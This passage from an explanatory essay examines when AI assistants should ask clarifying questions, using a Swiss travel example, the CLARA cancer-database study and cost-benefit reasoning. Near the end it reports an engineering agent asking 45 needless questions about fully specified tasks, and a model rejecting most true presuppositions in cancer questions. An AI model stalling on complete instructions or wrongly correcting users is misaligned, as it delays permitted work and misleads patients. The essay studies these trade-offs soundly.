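The savings reply fails at the third step, because it doesn't mention that its advice depends on when the saver will need the money.

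Much depends on the list, as a travel example shows. One question Malaviya and colleagues used asks for a five-day holiday in Switzerland, starting from Basel. Suppose an assistant suggests two days in Basel and Lucerne, a train to a mountain village, a day's hike over a high pass and a day by a lake, and adds that hostels would make the trip cheaper.

| Condition | Versions | Does the plan change? | Does the answer mention it? |
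|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Economy or luxury | Yes, different places to stay | Yes |
| Company | Alone or with small children | Yes, no long hike | No |
| Luggage | Suitcase or rucksack | Hardly | No |
| Time of year | July or January | Yes, snow on the pass | No |

Three conditions matter, and the answer mentions one. It was right to ignore the luggage. But the test can include the time of year only if someone thinks of it. Malaviya and colleagues print three follow-up questions for this example, about budget, activities and company. They used up to ten for each question, so one of the others may be about the season, but an evaluator with only the printed three wouldn't find out that the plan fails in January. Human reviewers judged most of the follow-up questions important and most of the sets of answers complete, but they weren't asked whether a follow-up question was missing.

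Changing one condition at a time can also miss problems that appear only when conditions change together. The plan might work for a family in July and for an experienced adult in January, but not for a family in January. Ten conditions with two versions each give 1,024 combinations, too many to review by hand. FramingQA's results suggest that a model may change its answer when only the phrasing has changed, so an evaluator should phrase each condition in several ways and count only changes in the answer that persist across phrasings.

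*CLARA* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) describes a working program that looks for unstated assumptions in questions put to a cancer database. A question such as "How common are TP53 mutations in lung adenocarcinoma?" leaves several choices open. The program varies one of three choices: which mutations count, whether the total includes patients whose tumours weren't tested for mutations, or whether to use only primary tumours. It runs the query both ways and asks the user to choose only if the two percentages differ by more than 5 points, or by more than 10% in relative terms.

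The choice changed the result in 115 of 330 comparisons. The choice of which mutations to count changed it in 79 of 82, while the other two choices changed it in only 36 of 248. So asking the user every time would have been unnecessary in about two thirds of the comparisons. The method works here because a computer can calculate the result under each reading and the designers had listed the choices in advance. Even so, Shukla and colleagues name another open choice that they didn't vary, which is whether to count patients or tumour samples.

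### When is it worth asking?

The cost of staying silent depends on how likely the assumption is to be wrong and how much harm that would do. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a long line of research that values a question by how much its answer improves the result. In its simplest form, a question is worth asking if

chance that the answer changes the advice × harm avoided > cost of asking

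Suppose one saver in ten will need the money early and would then pay a £300 penalty. Asking when they will need it avoids an expected loss of £30, which is worth the few seconds it takes, whereas asking whether the term includes a leap year might avoid a loss of only a few pence.

Instead of asking about a gap, the assistant could state a condition, such as "This is a good choice if you won't need the money for two years," and let the saver work out whether it applies. This is the approach in a developer's rule quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), under which the assistant should attempt most requests and explain what further information would help, but ask first when the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious. Stating a condition usually takes less effort than asking about it, but if an answer has 20 conditions, the saver may miss the one that matters.

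Shukla and colleagues measured this trade-off with 120 more questions, in half of which the ambiguity mattered.

| Policy | Needed to ask but didn't (of 60) | Asked needlessly (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 60 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0 | 60 |
| CLARA | 0 | 13 |
| A version using only a trained classifier to identify the ambiguity | 1 | 2 |

The classifier made fewer errors overall, but CLARA is the better choice if one missed ambiguity does more harm than 11 needless questions. That is plausible for medical research and less so for choosing a restaurant.

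Models are not good at deciding when to ask a clarifying question. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an engineering agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps) asked 45 questions about tasks whose instructions were already complete. When the researchers let it ask only about values it had labelled as assumptions, those needless questions stopped. But it failed to ask about some of the labelled values, and it got three tasks wrong that it had previously got right.

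Challenging the user's assumptions has a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues found that methods that catch more false presuppositions also tend to reject more true ones. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash presuppositions from questions about cancer, without any documents to consult, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. A patient who understood their illness correctly could easily conclude that they were wrong.

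Using their estimate that 13% of questions contain false presuppositions, Wang and colleagues calculated that simply answering the question gave the best results overall. At that rate, a method has to gain nearly seven points on those questions to make up for each point it loses on the rest. But this calculation treats a needless correction and an unchallenged false belief as equally bad. If the false belief is that a cancer patient can safely stop treatment, leaving it unchallenged could do far more harm than several needless corrections.
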